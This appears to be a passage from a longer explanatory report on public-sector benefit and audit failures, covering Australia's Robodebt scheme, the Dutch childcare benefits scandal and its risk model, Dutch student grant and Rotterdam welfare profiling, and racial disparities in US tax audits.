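In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the Social Security Act, and a policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. On 12 February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a briefing that the proposal would need new legislation. Morrison signed the briefing eight days later, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

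Such a law would have been hard to pass because it would have had to retrospectively change the rules for benefits people had received years before.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed what happened next. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of compliance, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging, but the plan was the same. Withnell had the references to averaging deleted from the draft and added a sentence: "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." On 25 March the Cabinet committee that approves spending accepted the proposal, which stated that no legislation was necessary.

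Withnell later gave two accounts of this under oath. He told the Royal Commission that his department had abandoned averaging, and he told the anti-corruption investigators that he had expected officers to use it only after a full manual investigation. The investigators believed neither account. If the second were true, Cabinet would have approved a scheme with no worked-out method and no valid costings. Withnell had also edited a July 2015 briefing, which reported that 60% of people in the pilot had not responded and that the department had billed them using the tax data.

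Nobody has suggested that he gained anything. The investigators describe an exhausted official working for a superior many of her staff feared, and they think he most likely gave up on integrity "in favour of a quieter life". They also think he probably came up with the false statement himself. They were not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues might have convinced him by then that the scheme was lawful.

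It is less clear how many people he fooled. By the day of the Cabinet meeting, the two officials he had lied to knew that the scheme still used averaging. They, or people above them, had accepted the last-resort argument or stopped resisting it. Finance department officials must also have known about the averaging, since the savings depended on it. The investigators accept that Wilson believed the assurance at the time, but the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. Still, a minister who read only the Cabinet proposal could not have learned that the scheme would use averaging.

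The government has since adopted rules to close this gap. Budget proposals must now state whether they need a change in the law, and officials must attach any legal advice on the question.

### Warnings from 2017 to 2019

Within months of the full launch, newspapers were reporting that some debts were demonstrably wrong, that some people first heard of their debt from a collection agency, and that a young man had died by suicide. In the Royal Commission's view, the government should have dropped the scheme or changed it drastically at the beginning of 2017, but ministers defended it.

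The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry that January. Social Services quickly obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers. The opinion allowed averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or court decision. When the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, staff drafted a reply that mentioned both the 2014 opinion and the new one. The version sent on 23 February mentioned only the new one. Wilson eventually conceded that she had probably made or ordered the change.

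After pressing further, the Ombudsman's office received the 2014 opinion on 1 March, along with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The reply presented recipients' chance to correct the data as the key difference, but this had been part of the proposal that Social Services originally objected to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew the reply was misleading when she approved it, and that she had reason to fear censure for having allowed the scheme to proceed.

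Her deception only partly explains why the inquiry failed. The Ombudsman's own staff had worked out how averaging operated, and an appendix to their draft report concluded that no statute authorised it. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, and the reason remains unexplained. The published report of April 2017 found that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it whenever anyone challenged the scheme.

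Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won because the tribunal found that averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's pay. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a private law firm sent a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, but officials did not have it finalised or act on it.

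Two lawsuits in the Federal Court ended the practice. In September 2019, while they were under way, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. It then settled the second lawsuit, *Amato*, and the court declared that such data alone could not establish a debt.

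### Two corruption findings and no prosecutions

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that hundreds of members of the public complained, and that an inspector found the decision flawed because the NACC's commissioner had a conflict of interest with one of the six. A deputy commissioner took over and began the investigation in April 2025.

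Her report found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. Under the Australian statute, corrupt conduct includes dishonesty in performing official duties, even without a bribe. The report cleared the other four: Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official; and Morrison. Halbert had worked on the false reply to the Ombudsman, but she had no first-hand knowledge of the events it described and had relied on documents and colleagues.

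The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he knew the scheme used averaging and had read, only weeks before the final proposal, that it needed legislation. It found that he should have asked why the final proposal stated that no legislation was needed, and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that ministers were entitled to treat a final proposal as their departments' settled advice. This was one of 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio, and the committee worked mainly from finance department summaries. No witness reported hearing him say he wanted to avoid legislation. If he had asked about the reversal, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. That last argument is weaker than the others, because the minister could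 have had good reason to ask even if the answer might not have stopped the scheme.

Morrison welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). He expressed sympathy for those affected and blamed officials for giving ministers wrong advice. He said that officials had conceived the scheme, that its implementation began after he had left the portfolio, and that the Cabinet submission had included a pilot as a safeguard. The online version did start after he left, but the pilot was already billing people by July 2015, when he was still the minister. The pilot achieved little as a safeguard because the department went ahead without properly evaluating it. Morrison also complained that Social Services had withheld its advice about legislation. His complaint is fair about the March proposal, but the briefing he signed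 in February contained that advice.

Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the referrals. The anti-corruption investigators made their findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. They can also force witnesses to give incriminating answers, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against the witness. Withnell and Wilson made their most important admissions in these compulsory hearings. Prosecutors could have used the two officials' earlier testimony to the Royal Commission, but the investigators judged that it was not enough. They wrote that it would have been appropriate to refer both officials to prosecutors if there had been sufficient admissible evidence.

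### The debts and the settlements

Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gives the most recent totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Other sources differ slightly. A Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* (2022) gives A$1.73 billion in debts and almost A$752 million collected, with the same numbers of people. The Royal Commission reports that the government refunded A$746 million and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The second sum presumably includes the first, since together they would far exceed everything the government had claimed. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from July 2023, gives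 a looser count of more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who received a letter but no averaged debt.

Unlike the fruit packer, some of the 433,000 people had owed at least as much as they paid, which the department found when it recalculated their debts from proper records. Their averaged bills were still unlawful, because the department had demanded the money before it had evidence that they owed it.

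The government announced the refunds in 2020, after the Solicitor-General had advised that it was bound to lose part of a class action over the scheme. The government settled that November, on the day the trial was due to start. The court approved the settlement, worth about A$112 million, in June 2021. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

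The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2021. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored that possibility, and that they knew of or ignored the risk of harm. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, so no court has ruled on that claim. Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 and called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration". He considered the case for misfeasance stronger from 2017 onwards, when the scheme continued despite plain problems.

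The second settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million. It includes up to A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. A company that helped fund the appeal receives A$35 million from the compensation money.

Someone like the fruit packer could take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss if she had repaid the false debt. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt notice harmed them. Either group can instead choose an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. It pays nothing to people who answered the first letter with their real earnings and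 received a debt calculated from those earnings.

According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the first payments should arrive before the end of 2026, and new laws will stop the government from taxing them or counting them as income. The court expects the individual assessments to take until July 2028.

About 116,000 people registered for the settlement, far fewer than the 433,000 the government had billed. One objector told the court that many victims now had to prove their injuries but had been too poor at the time to see a doctor or keep records. Beach accepted the evidence requirements as a fair way to divide a limited sum. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

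## How did Dutch childcare benefits come to treat parents as fraudsters?

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, affected about a tenth as many people as Robodebt, but they often lost far more money each. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay their childcare benefit, often because of small mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning risk score to help choose which parents to investigate, but much of the harm came from a rule that predated the software.

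### All or nothing

Dutch parents pay for childcare, and the state covers part of the cost through a benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share at 33.3% for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents who have received too much end up in debt. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

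Suppose a cleaner in Rotterdam has childcare that costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €11,520 and she has to pay the other €480, but she runs short one month and pays only €380 over the year. If the tax authority had reduced her benefit in proportion to what she spent, she would owe €96. Instead, it treated parents who had not paid their full contribution as having no right to any benefit, so she had to repay the whole €11,520. A late payment or a missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result.

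A high-earning family with the same bill and the same €100 gap would have received about €4,000 in benefit, so it could have lost no more than that. The mistake cost the cleaner nearly three times as much because her lower income had entitled her to a larger benefit.

The tax authority was demanding full repayment before it had a risk score. In the 2000s some childminding agencies applied for the benefit in their clients' names and never asked them to pay the parents' contribution. After investigators raided one of these agencies in 2009, the tax authority told the agency's clients to repay the money. Parliament asked the government to pursue such agencies instead of parents who had acted in good faith, but the minister replied that the law did not allow it. The Council of State, the final court of appeal for benefit disputes, ruled that the parents had to repay.

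### The crackdown of 2013

In 2013 a Dutch broadcaster revealed that a gang had been helping Bulgarians to register briefly at Dutch addresses, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and leave before anyone checked. Over about six years, more than 800 people had wrongly received some €4 million. None of this was childcare benefit, but Parliament demanded tougher checks on benefits in general. The tax authority responded by introducing the risk classification model, which scored applications to pick out suspicious ones. It also set up a team of investigators, CAF, to look for childcare businesses that helped their clients to cheat.

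CAF often assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of a suspect business's clients were fraudsters. In its best-known case, inspectors visited 16 childminders who worked for an agency in Eindhoven and found no evidence of fraud. Five months later the tax authority classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality. An 80% chance of fraud would exceed almost any sensible threshold for action, so the fault was in the estimate rather than the threshold.

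The authority also had to show that its data-driven fraud detection paid for itself. Amnesty International describes this as a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. The full-repayment rule strengthened that incentive. Suppose a check costs €100 in staff time. If parents repaid in proportion to their mistakes, the cleaner would repay €96 and the check would lose money. Under the full-repayment rule, the cleaner would repay €11,520, enough to cover that check and 114 others that found nothing wrong.

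### How the model picked parents

The tax authority used the model from 2013 to 2019 to screen new applications and changes to existing ones. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the inputs, drawing on their experience of past cases.
2. The software compared past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each input a weight. It could change these weights as it received new results, without a programmer's intervention. This was the self-learning part.
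3. Each new application received points for every risk factor it matched, and the points added up to a risk score.
4. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The authority suspended payments to the parents it had selected.
5. The official asked the parents for evidence and decided whether the claim was correct. The software did not tell the official why the score was high.

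The model used several dozen inputs, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, also includes the distance between home and childcare, how often the applicant had moved house, how many people had registered at the address, and the number of outstanding debts. Those debts probably included earlier benefit repayments, in which case a family that had suffered one harsh decision would have been more likely to face another.

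Officials had labelled past applications as incorrect under the authority's strict rules, which did not distinguish well between a forged contract and an unsigned one, so the model presumably learned to find both. The authority said it was looking only for inaccurate applications, not fraud, but the officials who reviewed the selected cases could label a parent a fraudster over even a small error.

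Parents had to prove they were entitled to the benefit, often without knowing what was wrong. Amnesty International reports that when parents asked which document was missing or which figure was false, the authority consistently refused to explain. The reviewing official might have been able to name a missing document but could not have told parents why the model had picked them.

### Intent, inferred from the size of the debt

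A parent with an ordinary benefit debt could make payments on it for two years while keeping enough to live on, and the authority would not collect whatever remained. It refused this arrangement to anyone it considered guilty of "intent or gross negligence".

Deciding whether someone acted intentionally normally requires evidence about that person. Amnesty International, citing the parliamentary inquiry, reports that the authority applied the label by default to parents it had marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. It used the €3,000 limit to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

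The average benefit was about €5,000 per recipient in 2021, so full repayment for a single year could easily put a parent over the limit. The cleaner would have met both conditions. She would have had to pay €11,520 at once, which is more than many low-paid workers could borrow. Families in this position fell behind with the rent, lost their homes or jobs, and sometimes broke up.

### Unequal treatment by descent

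In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority had broken the law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality as an input to the risk model, and searching by nationality when it suspected organised fraud. In one such search, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians. Officials also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

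The government told Amnesty International that using Dutch citizenship as an input did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is a weak defence, since the model gave applicants a higher score for not being Dutch. But in a letter to Parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the responsible minister recalled having endorsed the regulator's findings. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. It imposed another €3.7 million in April 2022 for the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a blacklist of people the authority suspected of fraud.

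The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, then measured how much treatment differed by descent, using data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. The results are on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. An odds ratio of 1 means parents of Dutch and foreign descent had the same odds of the outcome.

| What happened to the parent | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
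|---|---|---|
| Risk model selected the application | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "High allowance, high risk" rule selected it | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF investigated | 16.10 | programme ended |
| Authority applied the "intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Authority put the parent on the FSV blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

People easily misread odds ratios. If the model picked 10 in every 1,000 parents of Dutch descent, a ratio of 5.74 means it picked about 55 in every 1,000 of foreign descent. If it picked half of the parents of Dutch descent, the same ratio means it picked about 85% of those of foreign descent, a much smaller relative difference. The Institute also tested a process called the "calculator", for which the ratios were only 1.69 and 1.19.

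The Institute also did not adjust the figures for income, household type or how often each group's claims were wrong, so differences in error rates may explain part of the gap. The authority had no systematic record of the "intent" label, so researchers had to search officials' notes on each case. The blacklist figures are estimates. Each ratio is based on all recipients, so the ratio for the "intent" label includes any inequality from the selection that came before it.

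The Institute considered the evidence strong enough to presume indirect discrimination based on race or ethnicity. The tax authority therefore has to prove that it treated people equally in the individual complaints before the Institute. The government had earlier stressed that the data protection authority's 2020 finding of discrimination did not concern race or ethnicity. That was a fair reading of the 2020 report, but the government's point is harder to rely on given the Institute's data.

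### Was the model or the law to blame?

Amnesty International presents the model as discriminatory by design, but calls this a small part of the scandal. The journalist Jesse Frederik puts more weight on a strict law and on the courts that upheld it until 2019. His 2020 article on the affair was titled, in translation, "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators". The two accounts largely cover different parts of the affair, since the model helps explain who was investigated and the rules explain why an investigation could ruin someone.

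Suppose 10,000 parents of Dutch descent and 10,000 of foreign descent claim benefits, and 10% of the claims in each group contain a small paperwork error. In line with the 2018 odds ratio, the model selects 1% of the parents of Dutch descent and 5.5% of those of foreign descent for review. Officials then find errors in the claims of 10 families of Dutch descent and 55 of foreign descent. If each family repays in proportion to its mistake, the system is biased but the damage is modest, perhaps €96 a family and some weeks without payments. Under the full-repayment rule, the same 65 families could each owe thousands of euros. An unbiased model would have spread those debts evenly between the two groups, but each debt would have been just as large.

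Some of the evidence favours Frederik's explanation. The tax authority was demanding full repayment years before 2013, and the most unequal process in the Institute's data was run by investigators, not by the model. The government's criteria for recognising victims also point away from the software. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 3 July, the junior minister responsible lists five signs that the authority was prejudiced against a parent:

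- It stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- It asked for too many documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It found that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five describe how the authority handled the case, and none mentions the risk score or nationality. They closely fit the definition of hostile treatment.

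Removing the nationality input probably would not have made the model fair either. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the government's April 2022 review of the model, found that parents did not reach the highest risk group on one characteristic alone, and that most of those selected would probably have stayed there if any single characteristic had been different. People on low incomes, single people and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. Another input also had a discriminatory effect. It apparently reflected how old people were when they received a Dutch citizen number, which immigrants usually get when they arrive.

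The strictness of the law only partly excuses the tax authority. The 2005 act on means-tested benefits had no hardship clause, and officials could point to Council of State judgments in their favour. But in October 2019 the Council reversed its position, ruling that the authority could consider whether a repayment was proportionate, although Parliament had not rewritten the act. In a draft that year, a lawyer advising the government had written that the law allowed milder treatment, while calling full repayment "justifiable". The all-or-nothing rule was therefore one reading of the statute, which the tax authority adopted and the judges endorsed for years.

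Officials also had reasons to reconsider before 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the handling of the Eindhoven case disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, warned that it had acted reprehensibly, but her superiors did not change the policy. She is now the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

The designers' attitudes are harder to establish. Whoever included citizenship in the model thought it might predict errors, but they could have thought so without being hostile to foreigners. The search of all Ghanaian applicants and the remark about an "Antillean nest" are stronger evidence of prejudice, because officials themselves acted on the suspicion or voiced it. The pressure to recover money is better documented, but it alone cannot explain why CAF's targets were so often of foreign descent.

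### Compensation in 2026

Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023, and 69,577 applied, including some who were late. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 applicants as victims and paid nearly all of them at least €30,000, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The average award was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000. Statistics Netherlands found that about half of the recognised victims were born abroad.

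The award includes 25% of the amount a parent wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year that the problem lasted. If the cleaner had received her repayment demand in 2014 and her compensation decision in 2025, these two parts would come to €2,880 plus €11,000, or €13,880, well below the €30,000 minimum. About 61% of the recognised parents received no more than the minimum.

The compensation scheme also used a quick check, which missed many victims. The recovery agency first ran a short test on each application and then a fuller assessment, in which parents could tell their story. In the fuller assessment, it recognised as victims about 14,740 parents who had not passed the short test, and they make up a third of all the victims it has recognised.

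The ministry may also have made many errors in the parents' favour. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, nearly half the total. According to internal emails and memos, senior officials and politicians ignored warnings about this, which slowed help for the real victims.

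In her July letter, Palmen calls the NRC account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents who lost their benefit for supposedly not answering the authority's letters. If the agency cannot show that the authority wrote to them or looked into their case, this can count towards recognising them as victims. The burden of proof, which once fell on parents, now falls on the state. Palmen argues that postal records cannot settle who was a victim, because they show that a standard letter was sent but not whether or how the parent replied. She refuses to reassess everyone, and parents who received money by mistake can keep it. This spares real victims another investigation, but nobody will establish how many of the 43,753 awards were mistaken.

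Parents whose losses exceeded the basic award can claim more. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had applied, and the ministry expects about 26,000. The committee that used to assess these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government now offers two faster routes. A foundation called SGH listens to parents' stories and works out an amount, while an online desk called MijnHerstel lets them list their own losses. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long as MijnHerstel. SGH completes around 300 claims a month but would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline.

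By October the government expected to miss that deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), and Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. Courts can order the state to pay penalties for late decisions, but in June the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The ministry has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, according to its answers in the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), whereas the Bulgarian fraud that led to the 2013 crackdown had cost about €4 million.

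Parents who find the standard amounts too low can ask for an individual calculation, which the ministry began to open in the summer of 2026. They must provide evidence of their losses and make a plausible case that the benefit scandal caused them. For many parents, the events happened more than ten years ago. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill that would clarify which steps and deadlines apply to parents and to the municipalities that support them.

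Child protection services had placed children from a number of affected families in care, which is harder to put right with money. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to reassess all these children's files, but that as of September the reassessment was on hold.

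## Can a system disadvantage a group it has no data field for?

A group can fare worse under a system that has no data field for it, although many agencies cite the absence of such a field as evidence of equal treatment. One reason is that other inputs can be proxies for belonging to the group. Another is the designers' choice of what to predict, since searching for the most errors and searching for the most money can lead to different people. Deleting the citizenship field would therefore probably not have made the Dutch childcare model fair.

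### Dutch student grants: proxies chosen by hand

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home, and some students claim the larger grant without having moved out. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score to help decide whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple set of rules with three inputs: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. DUO scored more than 350,000 people.

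The distance rule makes some sense, because a student has little reason to rent a room two streets from home. But the designers relied on their own "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, and DUO never evaluated the result. The profile also explicitly ranked students by education, with those on the lowest vocational courses at the top. Amnesty International considers this discrimination by socio-economic status.

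None of the inputs recorded where a student's family came from, but all three were correlated with it, and small differences between groups can multiply when a rule combines inputs. Suppose that in one group of 1,000 students, 500 are in vocational education and 200 of those live near their parents, while in another group of 1,000, 300 are in vocational education and 60 of those live near their parents. A rule that flags vocational students who live near their parents would flag 200 students in the first group and 60 in the second. The first group is flagged 3.3 times as often because vocational education is 1.7 times as common in it and living near parents is twice as common among its vocational students.

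DUO's caseworkers then used further criteria to decide whom to visit, such as whether a student lived alone and how much floor space each resident had. These criteria probably correlated with descent too. Inspectors could arrive unannounced and question the neighbours. A change in the law had lowered DUO's burden of proof and allowed it to fine students as well as reclaim the money.

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported on 376 students whose lawyers had contested DUO's accusations. Of these, 367 (98%) had a migration background. The share may be different among all the students DUO accused, because the figures cover only the clients of 32 lawyers and rely on what the lawyers knew of their clients' origins. The education minister halted the system anyway and told DUO to check a random sample of students instead.

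The organisation Algorithm Audit then examined the score using national data. Privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, so Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by country of birth and origin. The audit confirmed that DUO's rules had disproportionately put students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk categories. These students also received a disproportionate share of the house visits.

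Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later examined whether an auditor could have found the problem without those totals. Their tool starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk classifications vary most. It then tests on separate data whether the most unusual cluster differs from everyone else by more than chance. They ran it on data for 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. The cluster with the largest excess of high-risk students contained more vocational students, students living near their parents, and people aged 15–18 or 25–50.

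This result is not very surprising, because the scoring rules used exactly those characteristics. The tool could show which students the rules picked out, but only the national statistics could show that many of them came from migrant families. The audits compared how often DUO classed each group as high-risk, not how often each group misused the grant.

Under EU law, a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantages one group is indirect discrimination, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The EU's highest court found indirect discrimination in Spanish pension rules that treated part-time workers differently, because more than 80% of those workers were women. DUO had never evaluated its profile, so it could hardly show that the profile was necessary.

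The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November it said it would reverse every decision based on the profile, presumably including some against students who really had lived with their parents. The compensation plan came to €61 million, which would be about €6,000 each if split equally among the almost 10,000 students DUO had accused.

In 2015 the highest Dutch court for benefit cases allowed municipalities to use risk profiles when choosing whom to check, citing efficiency and the importance of combating misuse. But in June 2026 Cursor's *State Commission* reported that a state commission on discrimination and racism wants agencies to check people at random or check everyone. The commission would allow profiling only if agencies first demonstrate that it is necessary and proportionate. DUO is nevertheless building a new system to detect misuse of the grant,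 which the education minister says independent reviewers will assess in advance.

### Rotterdam: proxies learned from past cases

DUO's designers chose their proxies by hand, but training a model can introduce proxies that nobody on the team has thought of. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a trained model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, along with training data the city had disclosed by accident, and published a reconstruction in 2023.

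The model had 315 inputs. Some were ordinary, such as age, sex and neighbourhood. Others included the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city, whether they played sports, and a caseworker's opinion of their ability to influence others. For some written comments, the only input was whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

The developers trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ended in a number. The software built each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, then combined the trees' numbers into a score.

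No input recorded ethnicity, but several described how well a person spoke Dutch. As in the childcare model, the label covered honest mistakes as well as fraud. If investigators had found more errors among people with poor Dutch, perhaps because those people had misunderstood the forms, the software would have learned to treat poor Dutch as a warning sign.

The reporters measured the effect of a characteristic by changing it in a person's record, keeping the other inputs the same and running the model again. Being a woman, being young, having children and having trouble with Dutch each raised the score. Sex had its own field, so anyone who could see the list of inputs could see that the model used it. The language inputs could disadvantage immigrants even without a field for origin.

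Changing one field at a time shows how a model uses that field, but it can understate the difference in scores between real people. In a decision tree, the effect of one answer depends on the others, so sex might matter only for people with children. A recent immigrant may also differ from a Dutch-born neighbour in language, work history and family circumstances at once. To compare groups, an auditor needs the scores of actual people.

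A high score in Rotterdam led to an investigation, not directly to a penalty. Before the reporters published, the city had stopped using the model and had concluded that it could not rule out bias. Its own audit office had warned of biased results before the city stopped using it. Rotterdam was also more open than the other cities the reporters approached, which is partly why outsiders know its model best.

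### American tax audits: more errors or more dollars?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race, but Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, at Stanford University, the US Treasury and elsewhere, measured how often it audited Black taxpayers. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, first appeared in 2023 and uses about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

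The researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. If a taxpayer's surname is shared by equal numbers of Black and non-Black people, the odds that she is Black start at 1 to 1. If her first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds become 2 to 1. If Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true.

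They then calculated the gap in two ways. The first method counted every taxpayer partly in each group, in proportion to the probability that they belonged to it. This blurs the groups together, so it tends to understate the gap. By this method, Black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 times the rate of other taxpayers. The second method fitted a straight line to the relationship between audit rates and those probabilities, and extended it to 0% and 100%. It put the figure at 4.7 times, but the researchers argue that this method overstates the gap in this case, so the true figure probably lies between the two. They used voter records from North Carolina, where people state their own race, to help check their estimates.

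Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it, but this explained only a small part of the gap. The main reason was that Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants.

The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the researchers built their own models from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Black claimants faced a higher audit rate than others when the models ranked EITC claims by the likelihood of an underpayment, but not when they ranked claims by the expected unpaid dollars.

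The two rankings can differ even if every prediction is accurate. Suppose a simple return has a 60% chance of containing a $500 error, and a return with business income has a 20% chance of containing a $5,000 error.

| | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Expected unpaid tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return | 60% | $500 | $300 |
| Return with business income | 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Ranking tax returns by the likelihood of underpayment, rather than the amount, leads an agency to audit simple returns instead of business returns. If Black claimants file more of the simple returns, this ranking will raise their audit rate, even if the system has no data on race and all its predictions are correct.

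A manager who wants to spare honest taxpayers could still prefer to rank returns by how likely they are to contain an error. In the example, 40 of every 100 audits of simple returns would trouble someone who had made no mistake, compared with 80 of every 100 audits of business returns. Tax officials call the share of audits that find nothing to correct the "no-change rate", and an agency can reasonably want to keep it low. Elzayn and colleagues found that pursuing this goal tended to widen the racial gap.

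Looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax also had this effect in their simulations, as did limiting audits of complex returns, many of which include business income. Both choices suit an agency with few experienced staff, because it can question a simple claim by post. American law adds pressure to look for wrong credits, since agencies must report "improper payments", which include overpaid credits but not tax that a business fails to declare.

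In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might make up a larger share of those audited than of the population. He stressed that the IRS did not consider race in selecting cases. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, and changes to how the agency selected returns. Fewer postal audits mean fewer audits of Black taxpayers, but the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other taxpayers could stay the same unless the new selection method changes which returns rank highest for audit.

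### France and Sweden

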